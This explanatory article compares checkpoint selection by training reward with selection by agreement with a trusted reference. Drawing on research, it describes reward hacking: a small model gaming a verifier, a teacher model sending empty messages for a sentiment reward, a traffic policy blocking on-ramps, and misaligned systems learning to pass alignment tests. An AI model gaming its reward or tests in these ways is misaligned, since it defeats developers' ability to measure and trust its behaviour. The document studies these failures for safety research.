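# Choosing training checkpoints by agreement with a trusted reference instead of training reward

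## The selection problem and its terms

Training changes a machine-learning system gradually, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Checkpoint selection is the choice of which copy from a training run to release, test further or train again. In supervised learning, where a system learns from examples with known answers, developers usually choose by the error on examples kept out of training. In reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and receives a score for them, the score is the obvious measure to use because it is already in the training log. Developers can also compare each copy's actions with those of a source they trust, such as recordings of competent people doing the same task, and this can lead them to choose a different copy than the score would.

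### Policies, checkpoints and rewards

A policy is the rule a trained system follows when it acts. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it as a function that takes a situation and gives a probability for each possible action. In chess, the situation is the board and the action is a move. For a robot arm, the situation is the readings from its cameras and joint sensors, and the action is a position for each joint. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is either the next fragment of text or the whole reply, depending on how finely the output is divided. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy at one point in training, so a run with ten checkpoints gives ten policies to choose from.

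The training reward is the score that training maximises. The true objective is what the developers want, and they can rarely compute it while training runs. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that properties such as truthfulness are hard to express in a simple formula. Developers therefore build a stand-in, which may be a model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, a set of tests for code, or a checker that looks at the final answer to a mathematics problem. Any stand-in gives equal scores to some behaviours that the developers would rate differently. For example, a checker of final answers gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation that reaches the same answer.

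The two scores can conflict even in a simple case, such as the cleaning robot example in the paper by Skalse and colleagues. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1, but the training reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen earns no reward but is worth 2. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards "hackable" when the two rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite order.

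Their definition depends on which policies are being compared. If the set includes all stochastic policies, they prove that two rewards always conflict on some pair of policies, unless both rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. A finite set of policies may contain no such conflict. A training run's checkpoints are a finite set, so the training reward may rank them correctly even though it would fail on other policies, but nobody can tell whether it does from the reward alone.

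### Why the last checkpoint need not be the best

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the training reward still rises while the true objective falls. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted system has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised system earns more reward even on new examples, but the reward is an imperfect measure of the true objective. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and repeated fragments of rare text that a faulty reward model scores highly.

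Reward and quality tend to rise together at first. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the policy's early outputs resembling the ones from which the developers built the reward, so the reward scores them reasonably well. In their account, strong optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in that material, where the score depends mostly on superficial features. Controlled experiments have found reward and quality curves of this kind.

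Not every imperfect reward produces such a curve. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a reward that equals the true objective plus a constant, which has the wrong value everywhere but still ranks every output correctly. Quality may also stay the same while the score rises. In one case Wahi reports, a revised prompt raised the pass rate on an automated judge's test from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's favoured vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The revision changed the instructions rather than the policy's parameters, but a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have drawn the same false conclusion.

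Another, simpler reason to distrust the last checkpoint is that reinforcement learning is unstable. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained three small language models on mathematics, saved ten checkpoints in each run and compared several ways of choosing among them. When they trained one of the models, Falcon3-1B, on grade-school word problems, its last checkpoint averaged 4.8% correct on a set of undergraduate-level problems, and the checkpoint with the highest training reward averaged 2.9%. On a set of competition problems, the highest-reward checkpoint did better, with 18.5% against 17.5% for the last. These are averages over three runs with standard deviations of about one percentage point, and the models had at most a billion parameters, so the figures are no basis for ranking the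 two selection methods, though they give little reason to follow either one blindly.

### Measuring agreement with a trusted reference

A trusted reference is a set of demonstrations, or another policy, that the developers judge acceptable, though not necessarily the best possible. Agreement is how closely a checkpoint's actions match the reference's actions in the same situations. To measure it, developers set aside some demonstrations before training as a selection set, which they use to choose a checkpoint. They use a separate test set only once, after the choice, to measure how good the chosen checkpoint is. Agreement can be measured in several ways, and the choice between them depends largely on what information the reference can provide.

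The simplest measure of agreement is the match rate, the share of situations in which the policy's action equals the reference's. Studies usually count the policy's most probable action as its choice. The match rate is standard in work on predicting human chess moves, and *Chessformer* (2026) applies it to 884,049 positions from online games. These exclude the first ten moves of each game, which a model can easily memorise, and positions after a player's clock first drops below 30 seconds, where human moves are noisier. A match rate therefore depends on which situations the developers count. *StudentSim* (2026), which trains language models to imitate individual players, explains that the measure suits recorded games because the record holds one move per position. Estimating how often a player would choose each alternative would require the same player to reach the same position many times.

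Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrated action, averaged over the selection set. Unlike match rate, it takes near misses into account. A policy that gave the demonstrated action a 30% chance scores higher than one that gave it 1%, even if both would have chosen a different action. Negative log-likelihood is the usual loss in imitation learning, where a system learns to copy demonstrations. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses this loss to teach agents to operate phone and web interfaces before reinforcement learning begins. A model that starts from such training has high agreement because the training optimized for it.

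Requiring an exact match is too strict for actions that are quantities, such as the angle of a joint, so developers use action error, the distance between the policy's action and the demonstrated one. Low error means high agreement. Mean squared action error averages the squared differences, so one large miss weighs more than several small ones. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, uses absolute differences, averaged over video frames, the robot's six joints and the steps the robot would execute before planning again. Errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts, so the number of steps affects the average. Checkpoints from one run share that number, but policies with different designs may not. Cowling also points out that a policy's training loss can measure something other than action error. Some policies learn to remove noise that the training program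 has added to demonstrations, and their loss measures how well they do this.

The fullest comparison is a divergence between the two distributions of actions. Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the common choice. For distributions P and Q over actions a, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)].

KL(P‖Q) equals zero when P and Q are the same, and its value depends on their order. With the policy as P and the reference as Q, it is large when the policy often takes actions that the reference hardly ever takes. Lambert describes this direction as the usual penalty in training language models. The opposite direction is large when the policy rarely takes actions that the reference takes often, and it is closer to imitation. The average negative log-likelihood of the reference's actions equals KL(reference‖policy) plus a term that depends only on the reference, so given enough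 data the two measures rank checkpoints the same way.

Match rate can rank policies differently than divergence does. Suppose a player, in a certain position, chooses one move 60% of the time and another 40%. A policy that always plays the first move matches 60% of the player's choices. A policy that draws its moves in the player's own proportions matches only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²), although its divergence from the player is zero. Sogliuzzo (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, found a similar conflict in models of 16 world champions. Letting the models look ahead before choosing a move lowered their match rate but brought them closer to the champions on a measure built from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. Because Sogliuzzo proposed that measure, the result does not settle which form of agreement is better, but it does show that anyone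 who reports "agreement" needs to state which form they mean.

When several actions are equally good, all these measures can show low agreement even if the policy acts correctly. For example, a phone user may be able to reach the same page through a menu or the search box. If the demonstrator used the menu, a policy that searches counts as wrong. Yang and colleagues call this partial verifiability, because the demonstration can confirm one correct action but can't show whether other actions are also correct.

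### The reference's situations and the policy's own

An average also needs a set of situations, which has two natural sources. One is recorded demonstrations, where the situations are those the demonstrator met. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes the procedure for phone agents. At each step of a recorded path, the evaluator presents the history, compares the model's action with the recorded one, and moves on to the next recorded step. A wrong tap counts as one error, but in real use it would also open the wrong page, and the agent would have to recover from a screen that no demonstrator saw.

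A policy can make far more mistakes acting on its own than its agreement with an expert suggests, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations, where further mistakes become more likely. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) consider a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert meets. Acting on its own over a task of T steps, the policy can make as many as T²ε mistakes. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, agreement along the expert's path would suggest 0.1 mistakes per task, but the worst case is 10.

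A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. Its expected reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of each reward multiplied by its frequency. Closed-loop success is how often the policy completes the task when its own actions determine what it meets next, so it depends on the policy's frequencies, whereas agreement on recorded demonstrations uses the reference's. Some failures cannot appear in the recordings. For example, Cowling's robots sometimes never left their rest position, but no held-out demonstration contains that failure because the demonstrator always moved.

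Measuring agreement in the policy's own situations requires a reference that can be queried, because developers must run the policy and then ask what the reference would have done in the situations it reached. Old recordings can't be queried this way. Ross and colleagues built a training method on this idea, in which an expert labels the situations that each successive policy visits. The method ends by returning the policy that does best on validation data, which is a form of checkpoint selection. For language models, the reference is often an earlier version of the same model, so the queries can be automated. The KL penalty that Lambert describes compares the two versions on text that the model in training has just written. Below, agreement means agreement in the reference's situations unless the text states otherwise.

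### Three rules for choosing

Let R be a checkpoint's training reward and A its agreement on the selection set. Developers can then follow one of three rules:

- Highest reward: take the checkpoint with the largest R.
- Highest agreement: take the checkpoint with the largest A.
- Highest reward behind a gate: fix a pass mark g, discard every checkpoint with A below g, and take the largest R among those that remain.

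The other two rules are extreme cases of the gate. If the pass mark is zero, every checkpoint passes and the developers choose by reward alone. If it equals the highest agreement in the run, only the checkpoint with that agreement passes, or several if they tie. No checkpoint passes if the mark is higher still, so the developers should decide beforehand what to do in that case, such as keeping the model they started training from.

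### An invented run with two possible truths

This example uses invented numbers. A developer clones a policy from demonstrations, then improves it by reinforcement learning, saving a checkpoint every 200 steps, starting with the clone at step 0. Agreement is the rate at which a checkpoint matches the trusted reference on 100 held-out decisions, and true quality is a score from 0 to 1 that the developer cannot see.

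| Step | Training reward | Agreement | True quality, Case A | True quality, Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 600 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 800 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 1000 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

In Case A, the policy learns to exploit the reward after step 600. A developer who selects by reward takes step 1000, the worst policy in the run, with a true quality of 0.25. One who selects by agreement takes step 0, which discards all the reinforcement learning, including the part that worked. Step 0 leads step 200 by only one decision in a hundred, well within sampling error. A gate at 0.70 removes steps 800 and 1000. Of the remaining checkpoints, step 600 has the highest reward and is the best policy available.

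Case B has the same rewards and agreement as Case A, but here the policy departs from the demonstrators because it has found better ways to do the task. True quality rises to 0.90 at step 1000, so selecting by reward picks the best checkpoint. The gate still removes the last two checkpoints and selects step 600, whose true quality is 0.24 lower. A looser pass mark of 0.50 would let step 800 through, raising the true quality of the selected checkpoint from 0.66 to 0.80 in Case B but lowering it from 0.66 to 0.45 in Case A.

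Researchers often judge a guide by its rank correlation with true quality, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how well two orderings of the same checkpoints match. Spearman's rho, the usual version, is 0.2 for agreement in Case A and -1 in Case B. Although the correlation in Case A is low, that is where the gate finds the best checkpoint. A gate only needs agreement to fall below the pass mark for the harmful checkpoints and stay above it for a good one, even if agreement doesn't rank every checkpoint correctly.

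Any fixed rule that uses only the reward and agreement columns must choose the same checkpoint in Cases A and B, because those columns are identical in both. The best checkpoint is step 600 in Case A and step 1000 in Case B, so every such rule is wrong in at least one case. High reward with low agreement can mean either that the model is exploiting the reward or that it has improved on the demonstrators.

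Distinguishing runs that exploit their reward from runs that improve takes outside evidence, such as an independent evaluation of the task. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a computing service on which some reinforcement-learning runs exploited their reward and others improved to the end. Training loss levelled off at a similar point in both kinds of run. A detector based on this levelling-off caught 38.3% of the exploiting runs and wrongly stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones. A detector based on two consecutive declines in a separate evaluation of quality caught 99.3% and wrongly stopped 1.5%. The researchers wrote the learning curves and gave the exploiting runs a decline that the evaluation could detect, so real evaluations should do less well.

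A developer without such an evaluation has to judge how likely each case is. In the invented run, the gate at 0.70 yields 0.66 in either case, while the highest-reward rule yields 0.25 in Case A and 0.90 in the other. The gate does better on average if the chance of Case A is above about 37%. Case A is more likely when the reward is easy to exploit, and less likely when the demonstrators leave a lot of room for improvement.

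## What mathematics says about staying close to a reference

In the invented run, reward and agreement together were not enough to distinguish a policy that exploits its reward from one that improves on its demonstrators. Several groups have worked out what a developer would need to know to tell them apart, and how much protection staying close to a reference gives. Most of them were writing about training, where a penalty keeps the policy near the reference, but some of their results hold for any policy, including saved checkpoints.

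### Why the training record is not enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer can't, in general, detect exploitation by studying the training run more closely. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic checker, the verifier, accepts or rejects each answer. The verifier may accept wrong answers but never rejects correct ones. The result holds even if the developer keeps every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step.

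The argument compares a case where every accepted answer is correct with one where some of the same answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both cases, and training depends only on the verdicts, so the record has the same distribution. An alarm computed from the record therefore goes off equally often whether or not the policy is exploiting the verifier, which means its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

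Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help. For any accepted answer and any monitor, there is an assignment under which the monitor mislabels that answer at least half the time. A training method that uses only the record also can't guarantee that it will make wrong answers rarer without making correct ones rarer too, because two assignments can swap which answers are correct and which are wrong. Dropping the assumption about rejected answers would only add possible assignments, so the impossibility would remain.

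Moya and colleagues also produced the problem in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then used audits, which show whether an accepted answer is correct, to adjust the training updates. Correctness rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

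Trusted demonstrations can supply some of the same outside information. Knowing that a demonstrated action is correct rules out every assignment in which that action is wrong, but it doesn't settle whether other actions are correct. The reason for trusting the demonstrations has to be something other than the reward. A penalty on large policy changes gives no guarantee either if it is computed only from the policy and the verifier.

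### Why reward first helps and then hurts

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains over-optimisation geometrically. A policy's occupancy measure is a list of frequencies, so it is a point in a high-dimensional space. The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so it increases at a constant rate in one direction through this solid. The training reward and the true objective each have such a direction, and the angle between the two directions measures how badly the training reward is misspecified. If the angle is zero, the training reward and the true objective rank all policies identically.

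Suppose a walker on flat ground wants to go east but follows a compass that points 60° north of east. At first, each step takes the walker partly east. The walker then meets a long wall that runs 10° west of north, and follows it in the direction closest to the compass's. Each metre along the wall is 0.77 metres of progress in the compass direction, but takes the walker 0.17 metres west. Progress in the compass direction represents the training reward, distance east represents the true objective, and the wall represents a limit on what policies can do. Training towards the reward becomes harmful only after it meets such a limit.

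The researchers turn this picture into a rule for stopping. Let θ be an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards, J(πᵢ) the training reward of checkpoint i, and ηᵢ its occupancy measure. Training should stop at the first checkpoint for which

[J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin(θ) · ‖M R‖,

where ‖M R‖ is the length of the training reward's vector after removing the parts that no policy can affect. The left side is the reward gained per unit of movement. When it is small, the run is moving at a wide angle to the training reward, and some true objective within θ of that reward could be falling. On the walk, ‖M R‖ is 1 and the rate drops to 0.77 at the wall. This is below sin 60°, or 0.87, so the walker stops there. If the rate of gain falls steadily throughout the run, the rule picks the checkpoint with the best worst case over all true objectives within the angle.

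To test the rule, Karwowski and colleagues generated small simulated tasks, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and collected 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. In the walk example, stopping early would lose reward if the walker had really wanted to go 30° west of north, which is also 60° from the compass, because sliding along the wall would then have been almost ideal.

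The rule needs no demonstrations, but it does need θ, which can't be calculated from the reward. A walker who assumed the compass was at most 45° off would compare 0.77 with 0.71 and keep sliding. The researchers acknowledge that if the true angle exceeds the assumed bound, the policy may end up as bad as one trained without the rule. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. In their tests, they could calculate it because they had constructed both rewards.

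### A guarantee for policies near the reference

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call the reference policy the base policy and the training reward the proxy. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective for the behaviour they have in mind. In a traffic simulation, for example, high average speed goes with short commutes as long as cars are driven roughly as humans drive. But a policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

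Let π₀ be the base policy, R the true reward, R̃ the proxy, and J(π, R) the average of R over the situations and actions that π visits. R̃ is an r-correlated proxy if r > 0 and

E₀[ (R̃(s,a) − J(π₀, R̃)) / σ(R̃) × (R(s,a) − J(π₀, R)) / σ(R) ] = r,

where E₀ averages over situations s and actions a drawn from the base policy's occupancy measure, and σ is a standard deviation over the same draws. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, measured on the base policy's own behaviour. The two rewards may differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never visits. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

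Their theorem applies to any policy π that never takes an action in a situation where the base policy has no chance of taking it. If μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of π and π₀, then

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ(R) ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)] / σ(R̃) − √[(1 − r²) · χ²(μ‖μ₀)] }.

The left side is the true improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations. The first term in the braces is the improvement in the proxy, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ²(μ‖μ₀) is the average of μ(s,a)/μ₀(s,a) − 1 over the state-action pairs that π visits.

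The chi-squared divergence comes from the proof, which standardizes both rewards and subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, and under the base policy it has mean zero and variance 1 − r². A new policy can raise the average remainder by visiting places where it is high more often. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that rise to the square root of the product of the variance and the chi-squared divergence, which is the amount the theorem deducts.

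Because the theorem covers any such policy, a developer could apply it to finished checkpoints. Suppose r is 0.6. One checkpoint has improved the proxy by 0.48 standard deviations at a divergence of 0.25, and a later one by 0.70 at a divergence of 1. The deductions are 0.4 and 0.8, so the theorem guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.13 standard deviations for the first. The lower limit for the second is −0.17, so its true reward may have fallen. The later checkpoint may still be better than the first, but the theorem can't establish that.

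This use is limited because estimating r requires some measurements of the true reward on the reference's behaviour, and because the bound may be too weak to justify leaving the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1 there is a task in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, but no permitted policy has a lower limit above zero. In such a task, a developer who followed the bound would keep the base policy, avoiding harm but missing the improvement.

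### Nearly the same actions, different situations

The theorem compares occupancy measures because similar actions can lead to very different places. For example, suppose a delivery route of 100 steps starts at a fork between a safe road and one that runs through a flooded ford. The reference takes the ford road 1% of the time, and a new policy takes it 50% of the time. After the fork, both drive straight ahead.

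The two policies behave identically on 99 of the 100 steps and differ only at the fork. There, the KL divergence of the new policy's choice from the reference's is 1.61, using natural logarithms. Averaged over the route, it is only 0.016 per step, because the average includes the 99 steps where the policies agree. But the choice at the fork determines which road the policy takes. The new policy spends half its time on the ford road, against 1% for the reference, and the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is about 24.

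Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of insulin treatment, where the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. The researchers also state a theorem that almost no divergence between action distributions can give a lower bound on true improvement like theirs.

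They prefer chi-squared to KL because it more heavily penalises behaviour that is rare in the reference. If a policy does something 100 times as often as the reference, that ratio enters the KL average as its logarithm, about 4.6, and the chi-squared average as the ratio minus one, 99. A policy can therefore do things the reference almost never does and still incur only a small KL penalty.

The experiments trained policies in five settings with different penalties, each with five random seeds. Besides traffic and insulin, the settings were lockdown decisions in a simulated pandemic, a grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model trained with a small reward model while a larger one served as the true reward. This table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

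| Setting | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Training without a penalty did worse than the reference in every setting, so even a crude penalty was far better than none in these settings. In the tomato grid, the occupancy penalty beat training on the true reward, which reached 8.54. With insulin, the penalty on actions brought no improvement over the reference, while the occupancy penalty recovered about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic it recovered only about 11%. The language model gave one reply per prompt, so its actions didn't affect which prompts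 came next and the two kinds of penalty are the same. The difference in that row comes only from the choice between KL and chi-squared, and it is smaller than the variation between seeds under KL.

These results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the table reports each one at its best strength, which a developer could not identify without the true reward. Occupancy penalties were also not always better. In traffic, a chi-squared penalty based on situations alone reached only −2.18, worse than the penalties on actions.

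### How small errors compound

Agreement on recorded demonstrations has the weakness shown in the fork example, because it measures actions only in situations the demonstrator met. A short argument gives the worst case of T²ε mistakes, a bound due to Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a task lasts T steps, with a loss of at most 1 at each step, and let εₜ be the chance that the policy departs from the expert at step t in the situations the expert meets. The selection set estimates ε, the average of these chances.

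Until its first departure, the policy is in situations that the expert would also have met. The chance that the first departure comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ. From then on the policy may be anywhere, and in the worst case it pays the full cost for the T − t + 1 steps that are left, counting the current one. Adding up the possibilities gives an expected extra cost of at most

Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ εₜ = T · Tε = T²ε.

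With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100 failed steps, which is the whole task, so 99% agreement guarantees nothing. A policy can reach this bound. If it always errs at the first step and matches the expert at the other 99, its average error is 0.01, but it can fail for the whole task if the first mistake is irreversible. If the policy instead has a 1% chance of error at every step, the worst case is about 37 failed steps, but the average error alone doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed.

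Mistakes do less damage when a policy can recover from them. If it can return to the expert's path within three steps of any mistake, and then errs at the same rate as before, 99% agreement implies roughly three failed steps in 100. High agreement is therefore better evidence of good performance on tasks that allow recovery than on those where one wrong action cannot be undone. A developer could also give more weight to decisions with lasting consequences, if someone can identify them.

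Even a tight version of this bound would only limit how much worse the policy is than its demonstrator. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish matching the demonstrations from doing the task. They define a task by a set of acceptable policies, and require the demonstrator to score well under a suitable reward, but not necessarily highest. If the demonstrations establish only that the demonstrator does well, there is little reason to prefer a checkpoint with 82% agreement to one with 79%, and more reason to treat agreement as a minimum requirement.

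### A reference that imitates the trusted source

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that developers often measure closeness to the wrong thing. A language model's reference is usually another model that learned to predict human text. Developers trust the humans, at least to avoid certain disasters, but a model can stay close to this predictor without staying close to what the humans would do.

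A policy can stay close to an imitator of people and still be far from the people themselves. Suppose people never take a certain action, but an imitator gives it a 1% chance because its data did not rule it out. The KL divergence of the people from the imitator is only about 0.01, so the imitator seems very close to them by this measure. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

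The gap can become systematic in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant in which the demonstrator behaves identically until some new event occurs, then maximises the reward. Data from before the event fit both equally well, so the variant loses weight only for its extra length. If it is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the original's weight. A policy that switches to the variant's behaviour after the event adds about 14 nats of KL once (nats are the unit of KL with natural logarithms) and almost none after that. More data barely help, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

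In one experiment, the researchers used the language model Mixtral as both the reference and a simulated student. They trained a second policy to play the teacher, rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and capped its total KL divergence from Mixtral over a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments). With a cap of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the KL divergence occurred in the first few replies. A cap of 10 nats produced a weaker form of the same behavior. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred those with the original model as teacher in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 84.7% with the 10-nat policy.

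When the researchers lengthened the conversation but kept the total caps the same, the average divergence per token fell, yet empty replies became more frequent under the 20-nat cap and stayed about as frequent under the 10-nat cap. As in the fork example, the average can be low even when one change is decisive, so developers should look at the total divergence over the whole task. The experiment covered one contrived setting and a few trained policies, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not test their whole theory, in particular because empty replies were simple for reasons unrelated to their high reward.

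How much the objection applies to checkpoint selection depends on what the developers trust. It applies in full if they trust an earlier model only as a copy of people, but if they have tested that model and trust it in its own right, divergence from it measures the right distance. Scoring checkpoints on held-out human demonstrations avoids relying on an imitator but still misses some of the same problems. Giving a 1% chance to an action people never take lowers a checkpoint's average log-likelihood by only about 0.01, and the demonstrations don't cover situations that have yet to occur.

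Cohen and colleagues keep KL divergence but propose changing the imitator. They prove that limiting total variation distance, another measure of difference between distributions, is worse, because the policy then uses all of the permitted distance to favour reward-maximising actions, even when the reference is perfect. Their proposed imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and asks for help when the hypotheses disagree. With high probability, a policy close to this cautious imitator is also close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator at a practical scale, so the proposal is untested.

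### Rare outcomes with enormous rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a problem that remains even if the reference is exactly right. The paper models the training reward as true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential rate. The paper proves that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the heavy tail comes from the error and utility is light-tailed, these policies are no more useful than the reference.

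Suppose the chance that the reference earns a reward above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. The chance of a reward above 1,000 is then one in a billion. A policy that raises this chance to 1% increases its average reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. A second policy that instead raises the chance of a reward above 100,000 to one in 10,000 increases its average reward by the same amount, at a divergence of only 0.0024. The second policy behaves like the reference 9,999 times out of 10,000, so a selection set of a few hundred decisions would almost certainly miss the difference.

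If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises utility without limit. To check whether rewards are light-tailed or heavy-tailed in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, used one of the models to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, and searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. Using the highest-reward input in 1% of cases would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.026.

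The catastrophe they describe is therefore possible, but these two models did not show it. A bounded reward rules it out but does not prevent exploitation in general. The digit verifier could award at most 1, and the policy trained against it still ended up 2.2% correct. The more doubtful assumption is that error and utility are independent. The researchers suspect that over-optimisation appears even where rewards look light-tailed because the two are dependent. They also note that training may never find a policy with low divergence and extreme reward, even if one exists.

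Kwa and colleagues point out that replacing action distributions with occupancy measures does not fix this weakness of KL. In the example above, by contrast, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 for the first policy and 10 million for the second, so it rises as KL falls. The inequality behind Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem limits the gain in training reward to that reward's standard deviation under the reference times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. As long as that standard deviation is finite, a policy with a small chi-squared divergence can't get an enormous reward. But the divergence is hard to measure, because it depends on how often the reference does things that may never appear in any sample of its behaviour.

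## How selection differs from training, and how a selection set is overfitted

The penalties in the previous section act during training, so every update pushes the policy towards whatever the penalty measures. If a developer uses agreement only to choose among saved checkpoints, the policy is never trained on it and so cannot learn to exploit it. But choosing among many checkpoints is also optimisation, and a checkpoint can score well on a small selection set by chance.

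### Rejecting candidates and training them to pass

Suppose developers have many ideas for training an AI system, and one idea in ten produces an aligned system, meaning one that pursues what its developers want. They also have a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned systems fail. They pick an idea at random, train a system, discard it if it fails the test, and repeat until one passes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the passing system is aligned are the starting odds multiplied by how much more often aligned systems pass than misaligned ones:

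(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.90 / 0.10) = 1.

Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance. In a batch of 100 systems, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. Since 18% of systems pass, the developers need between five and six attempts on average.

Now suppose they instead train against the test by adding a penalty for failing it. If the test is easy to evade, almost every misaligned system that fails has nearly the same parameters as a misaligned system that passes. Training changes parameters in small steps, so it is likely to reach that passing system before an aligned one. In the worst case, every system ends up passing and only 10% are aligned, the same share as without the test. Similarly, an examiner who asks strangers an unannounced question in French gets some evidence of who speaks French, but if she publishes the question a week earlier, people can memorise the answer.

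Rejection helps much less when good candidates are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of systems are aligned and an aligned system is only twice as likely to pass, a passing system has a 2% chance of being aligned. Combining tests can help if their errors are independent. In the first example, a second 90% test would raise the chance from 50% to 90%.

The main objection to this argument is that training on a test can also make aligned systems more common. Suppose training raises their share from 10% to 40% but also makes misaligned systems pass more often, so aligned systems are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. The odds that a passing system is aligned are then (0.40 / 0.60) × 2 = 1.33, a 57% chance, which is better than the 50% from rejection alone. This could happen if the test is hard to evade early in training, when the policy is still weak, and the behaviour it learns then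 persists. Whether to train on a test or hold it back therefore depends on how training changes both the share of aligned systems and how well the test distinguishes them from misaligned ones.

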